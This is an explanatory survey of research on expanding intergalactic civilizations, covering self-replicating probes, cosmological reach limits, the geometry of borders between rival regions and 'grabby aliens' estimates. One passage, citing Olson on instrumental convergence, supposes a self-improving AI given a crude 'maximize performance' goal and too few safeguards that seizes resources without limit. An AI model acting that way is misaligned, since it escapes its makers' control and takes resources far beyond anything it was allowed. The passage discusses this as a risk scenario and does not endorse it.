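# Expanding superintelligent civilizations that meet, and what this means for the long-run value of the universe

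## How an intelligence could spread between galaxies

An expanding civilization is a hypothetical civilization, or its artificial intelligence successor, that settles every galaxy it can reach. If several of them arise in different places, each controls a growing region of space, and some of those regions may eventually touch. The neighbours could then fight, strike a bargain, or merge into something new. The outcome plausibly matters a great deal for how good the universe turns out to be, because whoever controls a galaxy decides what happens in it, perhaps for as long as it has stars.

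Nobody has observed an expanding civilization, so all of this is inference, some of it much firmer than the rest. The distances and the speed limit come from known physics. The spacecraft exist only in engineering calculations, which are only as reliable as their assumptions. We can only guess what unknown minds would want to do with such spacecraft.

### Self-replicating probes

Papers on intergalactic expansion usually describe a self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the material it finds. A civilization launches a small machine at a distant galaxy. The machine coasts for millions or billions of years, brakes, and lands on an asteroid or a planet. There it mines rock, builds solar collectors, and makes copies of itself and then larger equipment, eventually including a new launcher. The launcher sends a second generation of probes to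 the other stars of the galaxy, where the process repeats. The founders supply matter and energy only for the first launches, since later probes are built from local matter and powered by local starlight.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates the initial resources required. It uses exploratory engineering, which asks what known physics would let a future civilization build, without predicting that anyone will build it. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do, under their own control, anything that happens in nature, and to automate any task they can perform. The first assumption allows for very small self-replicating machines, because an acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a huge solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. They settle on a replicator of 30 grams, which nobody knows how to build, and set an upper limit of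 500 tonnes, the mass in a very cautious design from 1980.

The project gets its power by taking the planet Mercury apart. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. A tenth of the energy goes into launching material into space, where factories turn half of that material into collectors that orbit the Sun and beam power back to the mines. Each round of mining and building takes five years and has more power than the last, so Mercury is gone in about 31 years. The result is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around a star. The exact inputs hardly matter, because growth is exponential and would finish the swarm in a small number of rounds anyway.

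Electromagnetic guns then fire the probes, which need to carry fuel only for braking. Braking is the hard part. The relativistic rocket equation gives the speed a rocket can shed:

Δv = c · tanh[(I/c) · ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here c is the speed of light, m₀ the mass before braking, m₁ the mass afterwards, and I the specific impulse, roughly the speed of the exhaust. The mass ratio sits inside a logarithm, so a modest gain in speed costs an enormous amount of fuel. A fission rocket needs about 31 tonnes to stop a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light. From 80% of the speed of light, the same kind of rocket would need 32 million tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore pair each engine with a speed it can handle:

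| Braking method | Launch speed | Probe mass | Galaxies in reach | Solar output needed, 30 g replicator | Solar output needed, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of c | 35 t | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% of c | 15 t | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% of c | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None (expansion of space slows the probe) | 99% of c | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

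The times cover sending probes, including spares, to every galaxy within reach. They are based on the assumptions that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's light into useful power and that the guns waste half of that power.

Armstrong and Sandberg identify rocket efficiency and dust as weak points in their own argument. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. To get one probe through, a civilization must launch R = exp(dAρ) of them, where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous grains. For the farthest galaxies R is about 31, which they round up to 40. They warn that if large grains were ten times as common, even leaving the Local Group (the Milky Way and its nearest companions) would be problematic. That seems too pessimistic by their own formula, since 40 probes would still be enough to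 reach galaxies a tenth as far away, at more than a billion light years. The farthest galaxies would need about a million billion probes each.

Energy is probably not the obstacle, since even the 500-tonne replicator requires only a few thousand years of one star's output. The open engineering questions are whether a machine can still work after sitting inert for a billion years, and whether it can build an industry starting from bare rock.

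Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, describes the process a little differently, as a moving front. "Expander" probes travel at a constant speed, collecting thin gas for fuel and to make copies of themselves. At intervals they release "seed" probes that brake and settle. Olson's "aggressively expanding" civilizations are what the economist Robin Hanson calls "grabby". In *Capturing the cosmos*, Olson's essay for general readers, life from Earth fills the Milky Way in less than a million years and the Local Group in 20 million.

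### How far a probe can get

Space between the galaxies is stretching, so a plain distance in light years goes out of date during the trip. Cosmologists get around this with comoving distance, which they measure on a grid that stretches with the universe, so that galaxies stay at nearly fixed coordinates. It equals the ordinary distance divided by the scale factor a(t), the size of space at time t relative to today. Light covers comoving distance at the rate c/a(t). As a(t) grows, a ray of light passes fewer and fewer galaxies per year, and the total distance it covers from today until time t is

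r(t) = ∫ c dt′ / a(t′)

In the standard cosmological model, dark energy, the unknown component that accelerates cosmic expansion, keeps a constant density. The scale factor then approaches exponential growth, doubling every 12 billion years, and the comoving distance that light sent from here today can travel approaches a finite limit. Nothing sent from here today can ever get past this limit, called the event horizon. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts it at 16.5 billion light years; Olson (2016), in *Long-term consequences of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, gets 16.7 billion from slightly different cosmological parameters. Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies inside the horizon, less than 5% of those in the observable universe.

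A slower craft reaches proportionally less. If it keeps up a constant fraction f of the speed of light, it gets f times as far as light and can settle f³ of the volume, so a top speed of 10% gives access to only a thousandth of the galaxies. Keeping up the speed takes work, because the expansion of space gradually slows anything that coasts. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes do coast, and they never get past about 4 billion light years, half of what Ord's rule would give a craft that kept re-accelerating. (Coasting also explains part of the gap between their 4.1 billion reachable galaxies and Ord's 20 billion. Most of the rest comes from their counting only bright galaxies.)

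About three galaxies become unreachable every year, a tiny fraction of the total. A delay of a million years loses roughly 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of a billion years about 20%. Ord points out that a civilization alone in the universe should be willing to wait millions of years if waiting made its probes slightly faster or its future slightly better. A civilization with rivals has less reason to wait, because it also loses any galaxies they reach first.

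The expansion of space limits how far settlers can travel, and it also eventually isolates the places they settle. Gravity holds each group or cluster of galaxies together, but neighbouring groups move apart. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years even light will no longer be able to cross from the Local Group, with its 55 or so galaxies, to the next group, and other groups will be cut off at around the same time. He calls the time before this the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation. A probe travelling at the speed of light, or at any constant fraction of it, would reach 99% of its reachable galaxies within 100 billion years, so settlement would be nearly complete before the isolation begins. After that, each group keeps whatever inhabitants it has, and no outsider can interfere. Distance divides a single settled region well before then, because a settler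 who travels more than half the horizon distance, about 8.2 billion light years, can never send a message home.

All of these figures assume that dark energy stays constant, and recent data give some reason to doubt it. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) uses the distribution of galaxies to measure how fast the universe has expanded. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) reviews its results, which suggest that dark energy changes over time when they are combined with data from supernovae and the cosmic microwave background. According to *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026), no single dataset accounts for the signal, but its strength varies with the choice of data and analysis. Uneven matter could also make a constant dark energy appear to change. In *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, Macpherson and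 Valogiannis (2026) simulated universes with unevenly distributed matter and constant dark energy, and one of their 20 simulated observers inferred values consistent with DESI's.

If the signal is real, the consequences depend on how dark energy changes in the future. If it fades until the expansion stops accelerating, there would be no limit on how far a civilization could travel. Ord notes that in a large enough universe, each expanding civilization would then meet others on every side, however rare they were. In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) fitted one specific model of decaying dark energy and found a 93.8% preference for a future in which its energy turns negative. The universe might then collapse, which would limit how long any civilization could last. The horizon of 16.5 billion light years remains the natural working figure,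 though civilizations would have more contact if dark energy weakens.

### Why superintelligence comes into it

Biological travellers are badly suited to voyages of this length and would not fit in a 30-gram probe, so an artificial intelligence has to run the replicator. But the more important reason for bringing in superintelligence, meaning an intelligence far more capable than humans in nearly every field, concerns motive.

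Olson cites an argument from AI research that acquiring resources is a "basic drive" of a generic superintelligence. Resources help with almost any goal that one can always pursue further, even if the system doesn't value them for their own sake. For example, a system that only wants to compute as many digits of pi as possible would seek more matter and energy to build more computers. This is called the instrumental convergence thesis. It describes a tendency, and it allows that designers could carefully build a system to hold back. It is also weaker for modest goals, since a system that wants one planet to be comfortable could run out of reasons to grow. But some goals that sound modest require a lot of resources. *How Will Our Species Survive in an Ever-Expanding Universe?*, an opinion essay in Scientific American, imagines a civilization taking stars from other galaxies to keep the Milky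 Way shining for trillions of years.

Olson concludes from this that expansion doesn't require civilizations to want it. Even if most advanced species are "monks who have forsaken all worldly gain", one of them may be careless with an AI. Olson had described how this could happen the year before. Somebody switches on a self-improving system with too few safeguards and a crude goal such as "maximize performance", which gives it no reason to stop at the edge of its solar system or its galaxy. One such system per enormous volume of space is enough. If that volume holds a thousand civilizations and 999 of them never leave their own stars, the remaining one ends up with practically everything.

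Olson concedes that human societies are hard to predict even over short periods, but thinks that a highly driven superintelligence would be easier to predict, and so possible to model, because it would push against physical limits and expand evenly in every direction. This simplification is reasonable for a system that maximizes something, but would be a poor one for a civilization with mixed feelings about expansion.

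### The doubt that anyone expands

Perhaps advanced intelligence turns inward. It might find everything it wants around one star and regard the settling of galaxies as a childish ambition. The sky gives this doubt some support. Armstrong and Sandberg ran their equations backwards to see who could have reached the Milky Way by now. Travelling at half the speed of light and starting two billion years ago, a civilization could have come from any of some 2.6 million galaxies. At 99% of the speed of light, with a start five billion years ago, the number is 388 million. Nobody seems to have come. One explanation is that civilizations are extremely rare, and another is that they are common and stay at home. (A third is that they hide. Armstrong and Sandberg think that taking over the cosmos discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly.)

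The best reply is that staying at home makes a difference only if it is universal. Every faction in every civilization has to lack the desire to expand for billions of years, unless somebody stops the factions that have it. Armstrong and Sandberg list several sorts of people who might go. Enthusiasts might want to fill the universe with value or with their religion, and Olson also expects a religious cult, more than science, to be the driving force. Dissidents might want to escape, and the expansion of space would protect them from pursuit if they left fast enough. A government that wanted to prevent such escapes would do best to send police probes to the other galaxies first, so it would expand too. Two civilizations that would both be content with an empty universe could also each decide to grab it, for fear that the other will.

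Olson accepts that nearly all civilizations may turn inward. His model needs some to expand aggressively, but it fits the empty sky only if those are rare.

This reply is strong against the idea that all advanced minds come to want the same thing, but weaker against a limit they all share. If no machine can survive the crossing, or copy itself reliably at the far end, then no civilization expands, whatever it wants. Armstrong and Sandberg answer that such a limit would have to apply to every technology of every species. That is true, but a law of nature would apply that widely. They also grant that their result barely affects one other possibility, in which some very early civilization has already placed quiet probes everywhere and keeps latecomers from expanding. In that case there would be only one region, with no borders.

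What follows therefore applies only if some civilizations expand and at least two of them start near enough to each other to compete for the same galaxies. Two civilizations that set out today at close to the speed of light would have to start within about 33 billion light years of each other, which is twice the distance to the event horizon.

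## Where two expanding regions meet

When two civilizations start near enough to compete, the border between them depends mainly on who started first and how fast each expands. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2017) calculates the border's shape for two civilizations that don't want to share galaxies or fight over them. It also assumes that both expand at the same constant speed, relative to the galaxies they pass, and that whichever reaches a galaxy first owns all of it.

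First ownership produces a hard border, where each galaxy belongs wholly to one side. This is plausible because self-copying probes multiply exponentially after landing, so they should fill a galaxy before a rival arrives from the next one. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, puts the typical distance between galaxies at about ten times their size. A front moving at a steady speed would therefore cross a galaxy in about a tenth of the time it takes to cross the gap to the next one.

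Another argument for equal speeds is that probes would spend far more time travelling than stopped. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, has probes stop at each galaxy for one thousand to ten thousand years and then coast for millions. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) infers that an ambitious civilization expands at very nearly the speed of its spacecraft, and that all such civilizations face a similar "practical speed limit". Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, also assume a single speed, partly because competition rewards faster expansion. They add that a front keeps its speed as space expands because it refuels along the way, and compare it to an aircraft, whose engine and drag set its speed through the air.

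These arguments apply to civilizations that go as fast as they can. They are much less convincing for one that expands at leisure.

### Why the border is a hyperboloid

The expansion of space looks like a complication, but in comoving distance it affects both fronts equally. Once the second civilization has started, each front covers the same comoving distance in any given period, so the first one's lead never changes. Suppose the earlier civilization's region has a radius of 2A when the latecomer sets out. Wherever the two fronts meet, the meeting point is then exactly 2A farther from the earlier home than from the later one:

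d₁ − d₂ = 2A

On a flat sheet, the points that satisfy this condition form one branch of a hyperbola. Rotating it about the line through the two homes gives a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the latecomer's home and opens away from the rival. If both start at the same time, the lead is zero and the border is a plane halfway between them.

The bowl never closes. On its open side, the latecomer expands to the limit of its range, r = v × 16.7 billion light years, with v as a fraction of the speed of light. Its final region is the part of a sphere of radius r that lies inside the bowl. Olson gives the volume as

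V₂ = π(C − A) · [3r²(C + A) − (C − A)²(C + A) + 2r³] / (3C)

where 2C is the comoving distance between the two homes. The formula holds as long as the regions are close enough to meet at all.

### A latecomer that sees its rival

Olson applies this to a young civilization about to launch its first probes. It surveys the sky, sees a rival 3 billion light years away that has only just begun to expand, and launches at once. It is already late, because the light took about 2.7 billion years to arrive and the rival has been expanding all that time. While the light covered 3 billion light years of comoving distance, a front moving at 90% of the speed of light covered 90% of that. The front is now only 300 million light years from the young civilization's home, although the survey shows no sign of it there.

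Olson's formulas give these final volumes, in cubic billions of light years:

| Common speed | Latecomer's volume | Latecomer's volume with no rival | Share it keeps | Rival's volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of c | 290 | 527 | 55% | 706 |
| 60% of c | 1,150 | 4,210 | 27% | 5,950 |
| 90% of c | 910 | 14,200 | 6% | 22,500 |
| 99% of c | 120 | 18,900 | 0.6% | 31,000 |

The latecomer in the 90% case still gets about a billion of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts inside the horizon, but this is fewer than it would have gotten if both civilizations had been limited to 60%.

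Far from the latecomer's home, the bowl straightens into a cone that points away from the rival. The angle between the cone's axis and its side has a cosine of A/C, which in this example is simply v. At 30% of the speed of light the angle is 73 degrees, at 90% it is 26 degrees, and at 99% it is 8. A cone like this takes in a fraction (1 − v)/2 of all directions, so the latecomer's volume is roughly proportional to

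v³ · (1 − v)/2

A higher common speed lets the latecomer go farther, which raises the v³ term, but it also narrows the cone, because the rival has made more of its head start. The product peaks at v = 3/4. With the homes 3 billion light years apart, the exact formula peaks at about 74% of the speed of light, with a volume of about 1,350. (This concerns a speed limit that both civilizations share. A latecomer that found a better engine on its own would benefit from it.)

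The figure for 99% of the speed of light is less certain than the others, because real probes would hop from galaxy to galaxy instead of travelling in straight lines. Olson measured the detour on a map of 44,215 simulated galaxies, allowing no hop longer than 60 million light years, and found that the path to a galaxy was on average 1.1% longer than the direct line. This is good support for treating the front as a smooth sphere, but even a small detour matters for the latecomer's share at high speed, which depends on how much slower the front is than light. A 1.1% detour cuts the front's net speed from 99% to about 98%, which roughly doubles the latecomer's volume, from 120 to 240, though the latecomer still loses nearly everything it could have had.

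A civilization also loses more by waiting if it has a rival. Ord's lone civilization could spend millions of years preparing and lose almost nothing. In the 90% case, a latecomer that took another 100 million years to prepare would lose nearly a third of its final volume, compared with about 2% if it were alone. If the rival's front kept advancing, the latecomer would lose its home galaxy too after about 340 million years. If the two had started at the same time, each would have kept 57% of what it could have had alone.

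The rival's distance makes surprisingly little difference to the volume the latecomer gets. Olson takes 8 billion light years as about the greatest distance at which a rival is likely to be visible, since light from farther away set out before the universe was ready for advanced life. At 90% of the speed of light, moving the rival from a quarter of a billion light years away to 8 billion raises the latecomer's volume only from about 730 to 1,250. A more distant rival must have started earlier for its light to be here now, so it has a longer head start, and the angle of the cone stays the same.

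All this assumes that the latecomer sees its rival just as the rival starts to expand. A rival that already looks large in the sky has a longer lead and will take more, while one that started too recently to be visible will take less. Fast rivals will usually be invisible, because their probes arrive soon after their light. A civilization 3 billion light years away that expands at 90% of the speed of light is visible here now, but yet to arrive, only if it started within a particular window of about 270 million years. At 99%, the window is about 25 million years. So the most damaging sightings in the table are also the least likely, and an empty sky is poor evidence that no fast neighbour is on its way.

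### Trapped between two rivals

If the latecomer sees two rivals, it keeps only the space inside both bowls. Far from home, these bowls are cones, each pointing away from one rival. At a high enough expansion speed, the cones are too narrow to overlap, so the latecomer runs into a border in every direction. Olson calls such a civilization trapped.

Suppose both rivals are at the same distance 2C, both have only just become visible, and the angle between them in the sky is θ. The last direction to stay open is the one that points directly away from the midpoint between them. At the critical speed, all three civilizations reach the limit of their range at a single point in that direction. Olson's condition for this simplifies to

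v²(C + X) − vX cos(θ/2) − C = 0

where X is the horizon distance of 16.7 billion light years. For rivals 3 billion light years away and 90 degrees apart, the critical speed is about 76% of the speed of light. Rivals on opposite sides of the sky trap the latecomer at anything above 29%, while two rivals close together in the sky can do it only near the speed of light.

Two rivals in random directions from a latecomer are more than 90 degrees apart half the time. At an expansion speed of 76% of the speed of light, about half of all such pairs would therefore trap the latecomer. At 90%, the rivals need to be only 57 degrees apart, and more than three quarters of pairs would trap it. A trapped civilization still owns everything inside its borders, but Olson finds that its final volume falls quickly as the common speed rises past the critical value. Hanson and colleagues see a similar pattern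 in simulations with many civilizations, where late starters tend to end up with small regions between larger, older ones.

### When one civilization is faster

Equal speed is probably the weakest of Olson's assumptions. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, points out that a civilization with a fixed stock of matter can build many slow probes or fewer fast ones. If it turns a fraction f of its matter into probes and converts the rest perfectly into launch energy, the probes can travel at

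v = c√(1 − f²)

Using half the matter for probes lets them travel at 87% of the speed of light, while using nine tenths limits them to 44%. Two civilizations with identical technology could therefore expand at different speeds if they wanted different numbers of probes.

Patience can also buy speed. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group launches directly at a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group, whose probes would have taken 361 years, first spends some time collecting resources nearby and then arrives after 214. In general, a launch that comes d years later but travels faster wins a race over distance L if

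L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

Over a billion light years, at speeds near that of light, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. But dust and radiation eventually limit speed, and more resources can't raise that limit much. If civilizations all reach it, they would again be in something like Olson's case.

*Growth Competitions on Spherically Symmetric Riemannian Manifolds* (Assouline, 2021) shows mathematically that when two sets grow at different speeds in ordinary static space, the faster one always ends up enclosing the slower one. Both sets start growing at the same moment from different points, and neither can enter the other's territory. If one grows λ times as fast as the other, every point of the border on the side facing the faster set is λ times as far from the faster set's starting point as from the slower one's, so that part is an arc of a circle. The faster set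 has to go around to get behind the slower one, and there the border follows two logarithmic spirals that meet at the back.

How much it gets before then depends heavily on λ. If the starting points are a distance ℓ apart, the spirals close behind the slower set at a distance from its start of

ℓ/√(λ² − 1) · exp[π / (2√(λ² − 1))]

That distance is 1.4ℓ if the faster set is twice as fast, 3.6ℓ if it is 50% faster, and 67ℓ if it is 10% faster.

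Hanson and colleagues handle the expansion of space with a standard change of coordinates that makes space look static. They use comoving distance and conformal time, which advances more slowly as space grows. Speeds and angles stay the same, so Assouline's geometry still applies. But with constant dark energy, only about 16.7 billion years of conformal time remain, however long the universe lasts, which sets a deadline that static space doesn't have.

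Suppose two civilizations 3 billion light years apart start expanding today. If their speeds are 90% and 45% of the speed of light, the faster one spreads around the slower one and closes a ring 4.3 billion light years behind the slower one's home, well within the 7.5 billion light years the slower one could otherwise reach. If the speeds are 90% and 60%, the ring would close at 10.9 billion light years, but the slower civilization can never get past 10 billion, so the ring never closes. With a speed advantage of 10%, closing the ring would take 200 billion light years. A modest speed advantage therefore shifts the border and bends it around the slower civilization without enclosing it.

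A civilization could have both a head start and a speed advantage. For this case, *A Geometric Perspective on First-Passage Competition* (2012) finds the same logarithmic spirals along with Cartesian ovals, curves on which the distance to one fixed point equals a multiple of the distance to another plus a constant. Given unlimited time, the slower side still loses out when growth is irregular. *First-passage competition with different speeds* proves that in a model of random growth at unequal speeds, the two sides can't both end up with a positive fraction of space. In *A stochastic model for competing growth on R^d* (2015), a side with a large enough lead will very probably form a layer that completely surrounds the other.

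Enclosure by going round also assumes that nobody can pass through occupied territory. But a probe coasting between galaxies needs nothing from them, so a faster civilization might fly straight through its neighbour's region and settle the far side. With a twofold speed advantage, it would then confine the neighbour to a distance of ℓ on that side instead of 1.4ℓ. Stopping this would require the slower civilization to intercept small, fast objects across a vast volume. (At equal speeds the problem doesn't arise. By the time a probe had crossed the neighbour's region, the neighbour would already have settled whatever lay beyond.)

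### Empty gaps and shared galaxies

Civilizations that expand slowly may never meet. In Olson's sighting example, the two regions never meet if both expand at the same speed and that speed is below about 8% of the speed of light. For a rival 8 billion light years away, the threshold is about 19%. Each civilization would eventually see the other's region, because light travels farther than probes do, but neither could cross the gap. The galaxies in between would stay unclaimed unless a third civilization arose near enough to take them.

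Where regions do touch, Olson expects only "a rare shared galaxy at the boundary". That seems right as a proportion. If probes take a million years to fill a galaxy, two civilizations could share only the galaxies that both fronts reach within a million years of each other. In the 90% example, these are very roughly a tenth of a percent of the latecomer's region, which would still be something like a million galaxies settled by both civilizations.

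Most settlers who meet a neighbour would have to deal with it without guidance from home. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) calculates that if a civilization expands at more than about 26% of the speed of light, most of its final volume can never send a signal back to the home galaxy. In the 90% example, the latecomer's border starts 150 million light years from home and extends to about 15 billion, nearly twice the maximum distance from which settlers can still send a signal home.

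## How many regions there would be, and how large

The number and size of the regions depend on how often expanding civilizations start. Nobody has seen one start, so estimates rely on when humans appeared and on the fact that nobody seems to have taken over our galaxy, both of which are weak evidence. Most estimates imply regions hundreds of millions or billions of light years across, but the same evidence is compatible with there being no other expanding civilization within our reach.

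### Bubbles that grow until they touch

Olson borrowed the mathematics from physics. In some phase transitions, bubbles of a new state appear at random places, grow at high speed and run into each other until the new state fills all of space. Cosmologists have equations for this in the early universe, and the same equations work for civilizations that start at random places and expand in every direction. The fraction of space that nobody has claimed by time t is

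g(t) = exp[−∫₀ᵗ f(t′) V(t′, t) dt′]

Here f(t′) is the start rate at an earlier time t′, meaning the number of expanding civilizations that start per unit of comoving volume per unit of time. V(t′, t) is the comoving volume that a civilization starting at t′ would fill by time t if nobody got in its way. At a constant speed v,

V(t′, t) = (4π/3) · [∫ v dt″ / a(t″)]³

with the integral running from t′ to t, and a(t″) the scale factor.

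The formula comes from considering any one galaxy. A civilization that started at time t′ has reached that galaxy by time t only if it started within a volume V(t′, t) around it. The integral is therefore the expected number of starts, over all earlier times, that were close enough to have reached the galaxy by time t. If starts are random and independent, and the expected number is m, the probability that none has happened is e⁻ᵐ.

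The integral also counts civilizations that start inside space another civilization already holds, where they could not really expand. This doesn't affect the result as long as every civilization expands at the same speed, because the expansion counted for these extra civilizations never gets ahead of the front that surrounds them. If speeds differed, the integral could wrongly count a fast civilization as expanding beyond the slower region around it, so Olson uses a longer set of equations for that case.

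In a simplified case, space is static, the start rate is constant and the clock begins when the first civilizations could appear. The exponent then becomes −(π/3) f v³ t⁴. With 0.001 starts per cubic billion light years per billion years, and fronts moving at half the speed of light, civilizations have claimed half of space after about 8.5 billion years. Over all time, the number of starts in unclaimed space is ∫ f g dt, or 0.0085 per cubic billion light years. The mean volume of a final region is one divided by this number, about 118 cubic billion light years, equal to a sphere with a radius of 3 billion light years. At the galaxy density implied by Ord's count, a region of that size would contain about 125 million galaxies.

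Region sizes vary widely around the mean. In the toy case, a civilization that starts at the beginning gets about 390 cubic billion light years on average, and one that starts when half of space is already taken gets about 10.

The average size of a region grows more slowly than the rarity of starts. If starts were 10,000 times rarer, the mean region would be only 1,000 times larger in volume, because civilizations would grow for ten times as long before they met and so become ten times as wide. Speed has a stronger effect on which civilizations claim the most space. The timetable depends on the start rate times the cube of the expansion speed (f v³), so civilizations that expand 50 times more slowly would have to start 125,000 times as often to claim space at the same pace.

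Real space expands, and early stars had few planets. Olson allows for both by tying the start rate to the number of Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old. In Olson's baseline scenario, fronts move at half the speed of light and the start rate is about ten times that of the toy case. Civilizations would already hold 88% of the universe. One that started today would get 0.31 cubic billion light years on average, still about 300 times the volume of the Virgo supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own. The earliest civilizations would get hundreds of times more.

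### Reading the start rate from our own date

Olson chose those inputs because they give convenient timescales. In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, Olson (2018) tries to infer the start rate from the fact that humans appeared about 13.75 billion years after the Big Bang in a galaxy that no other civilization had taken. If expanding civilizations were common and fast, they would have filled the universe long ago, and almost all civilizations at our stage would have appeared earlier than we did, while there were still empty galaxies.

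The dates at which such civilizations appear follow the product f(t)g(t), where f is how often life gets that far and g is how much empty space remains. Olson assumes that humans arrived at the average date, or one or two standard deviations late. For each of these dates, only one start rate fits each expansion speed. Olson combines the three arrival dates with nine speeds and three models of how often radiation from events such as gamma-ray bursts sets back evolution, which gives 81 scenarios. Some results from the middle model are below, with start rates per cubic billion light years per billion years.

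| Speed | Start rate if we arrived at the average date | Civilizations we should be able to see | Start rate if we are two standard deviations late | Civilizations we should be able to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of c | 0.055 | 57 | 1.8 | 1,800 |
| 50% of c | 0.00044 | 0.4 | 0.014 | 13 |
| 90% of c | 0.000075 | 0.02 | 0.0024 | 0.7 |

The counts of visible civilizations assume telescopes with unlimited range. If civilizations expand at 90% of the speed of light, all nine scenarios predict fewer than one visible civilization, so seeing none would not be surprising.

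Olson gives 0.001 as a typical start rate, which is also the rate in the toy case. At that rate, there would be one start every billion years in a sphere of radius 5 billion light years, which contains perhaps a hundred million large galaxies.

This method limits how common expanding civilizations can be, but it can't show that any exist. If there are none, the same model of planets and gamma-ray bursts gives an average arrival date of 15.6 billion years with a standard deviation of 5.5 billion, so our date would be unremarkable. To argue from our date that others expand, one has to show that the date would be strange if nobody did.

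### Hard steps and human earliness

Hanson and colleagues try to show this, with a model of evolution that the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. Carter supposed that getting from dead matter to a technological species takes several steps in a fixed order, such as the origin of life or of complex cells. Some of the steps are "hard", meaning that the average wait for them is much longer than a planet stays habitable. If a planet is habitable for a time T and there are n hard steps with average waits a₁ to aₙ, the chance of completing all of them in time is roughly

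P ≈ Tⁿ / (n! · a₁ · a₂ · … · aₙ)

Each step has about a T/a chance of happening within the window, and the factor n! is there because the steps must happen in the right order. Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953, because a tumour typically requires six or seven rare mutations in one cell.

The number of hard steps, n, can be estimated from their timing. The model implies that on the rare planets where every hard step happens in time, the steps are evenly spaced on average, even if some are much harder than others. Each takes about T/(n + 1), and about the same amount of time remains after the last one. Earth's window is about 5.4 billion years long, of which about 1.1 billion remain. If the remaining time is typical, there were about 3.9 hard steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and if that gap is typical, there were about 12.5.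 These are crude estimates from a single planet. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle value and treat 3 to 12 as plausible, after considering that the power for a whole galaxy differs somewhat from the power for one planet.

Under the power law, a planet's chance of producing a technological species rises steeply with how long it stays habitable. With six hard steps, a planet habitable for 100 billion years is about 40 million times as likely to produce one as a planet with Earth's habitable window. About 95% of stars outlive the Sun, and some last two thousand times as long. If their planets can support life, nearly all technological species should appear in the far future, which makes humans extremely early. Hanson and colleagues find that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than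 50 billion years. With six steps, humans are among the earliest 11% of advanced life even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years.

Hanson and colleagues explain our early appearance by proposing that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe and prevent new ones from appearing in their regions. Every civilization that finds itself in an empty galaxy would then have to be early, and our date would be ordinary among them. Others have suggested instead that small, long-lived stars don't have habitable planets, because the stars flare or because the planets always keep the same side facing the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that these problems rule out such planets only if advanced life has to follow a path much like Earth's. An ocean world, for example, would avoid most of them.

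### Three parameters and what they imply

The full model by Hanson and colleagues requires three numbers. The chance that an expanding civilization has started in a given small volume by time t is (t/k)ⁿ, unless another civilization has already arrived there. The power n comes from the hard steps. Hanson and colleagues estimate the timescale k by treating today's date as a random draw from the dates at which expanding civilizations start. This is meant to work even if humans never expand, as long as we had some chance of doing so, just as you could estimate a planet's gravity from how high you could jump, without jumping. The third number is the common speed of expansion, which has to be high because slow civilizations would be visible as huge patches in the sky. Because we see no such patches, they consider speeds below about a third of the speed of light a poor fit, and settle on more than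 half.

A computer then scatters possible starts through a box of space and time, and deletes every start that lies inside the region of an earlier one. From many such runs, Hanson and colleagues estimate that:

- expanding civilizations already control 40–50% of the volume of the universe
- each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies
- our descendants, if they expanded, would meet another one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

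With a power of six and an expansion speed of half the speed of light, in half of all outcomes the first meeting happens between 490 million and 2.2 billion years after the start. With a power of twelve and three quarters of the speed of light, the range is 190 to 880 million years.

Based on the galaxy counts, these regions would have radii of about 200 million to 1.5 billion light years, and the space inside our event horizon would hold between 1,000 and 400,000 of them. They would be much smaller than the regions in the toy case, mainly because of the power law. When the chance of a start rises steeply with time, many civilizations start at almost the same time and block each other before any gets far. If starts in the toy case followed a sixth-power law, with half of space occupied after 8.5 billion years as before, the mean volume of a region would fall from 118 to about 5 cubic billion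 light years.

Hanson and colleagues compare a power law with a more detailed model of star formation. The power law is accurate to within a factor of two in most cases, but it fits poorly if humans are among the very first to arrive, because most civilizations would then start after star formation had declined. Their results for the largest regions and latest meetings are therefore the least reliable.

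Their model is also discouraging for the search for aliens that don't expand. If only one civilization in R goes on to expand, R must be more than ten thousand for us to expect that even one other civilization has ever existed in our galaxy. For us to expect one to be active there now, R must be more than ten million, assuming civilizations last a million years on average. Someone who thinks humanity has a decent chance of expanding should therefore expect the Milky Way to contain no other civilizations.

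### What our existence is evidence for

All of these estimates treat our own existence as evidence about the rest of the universe, using rules called anthropic assumptions. Philosophers disagree about which rule is right, and the choice can change the estimates by many orders of magnitude. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, a 2022 Center on Long-Term Risk report by Cook, compares three approaches.

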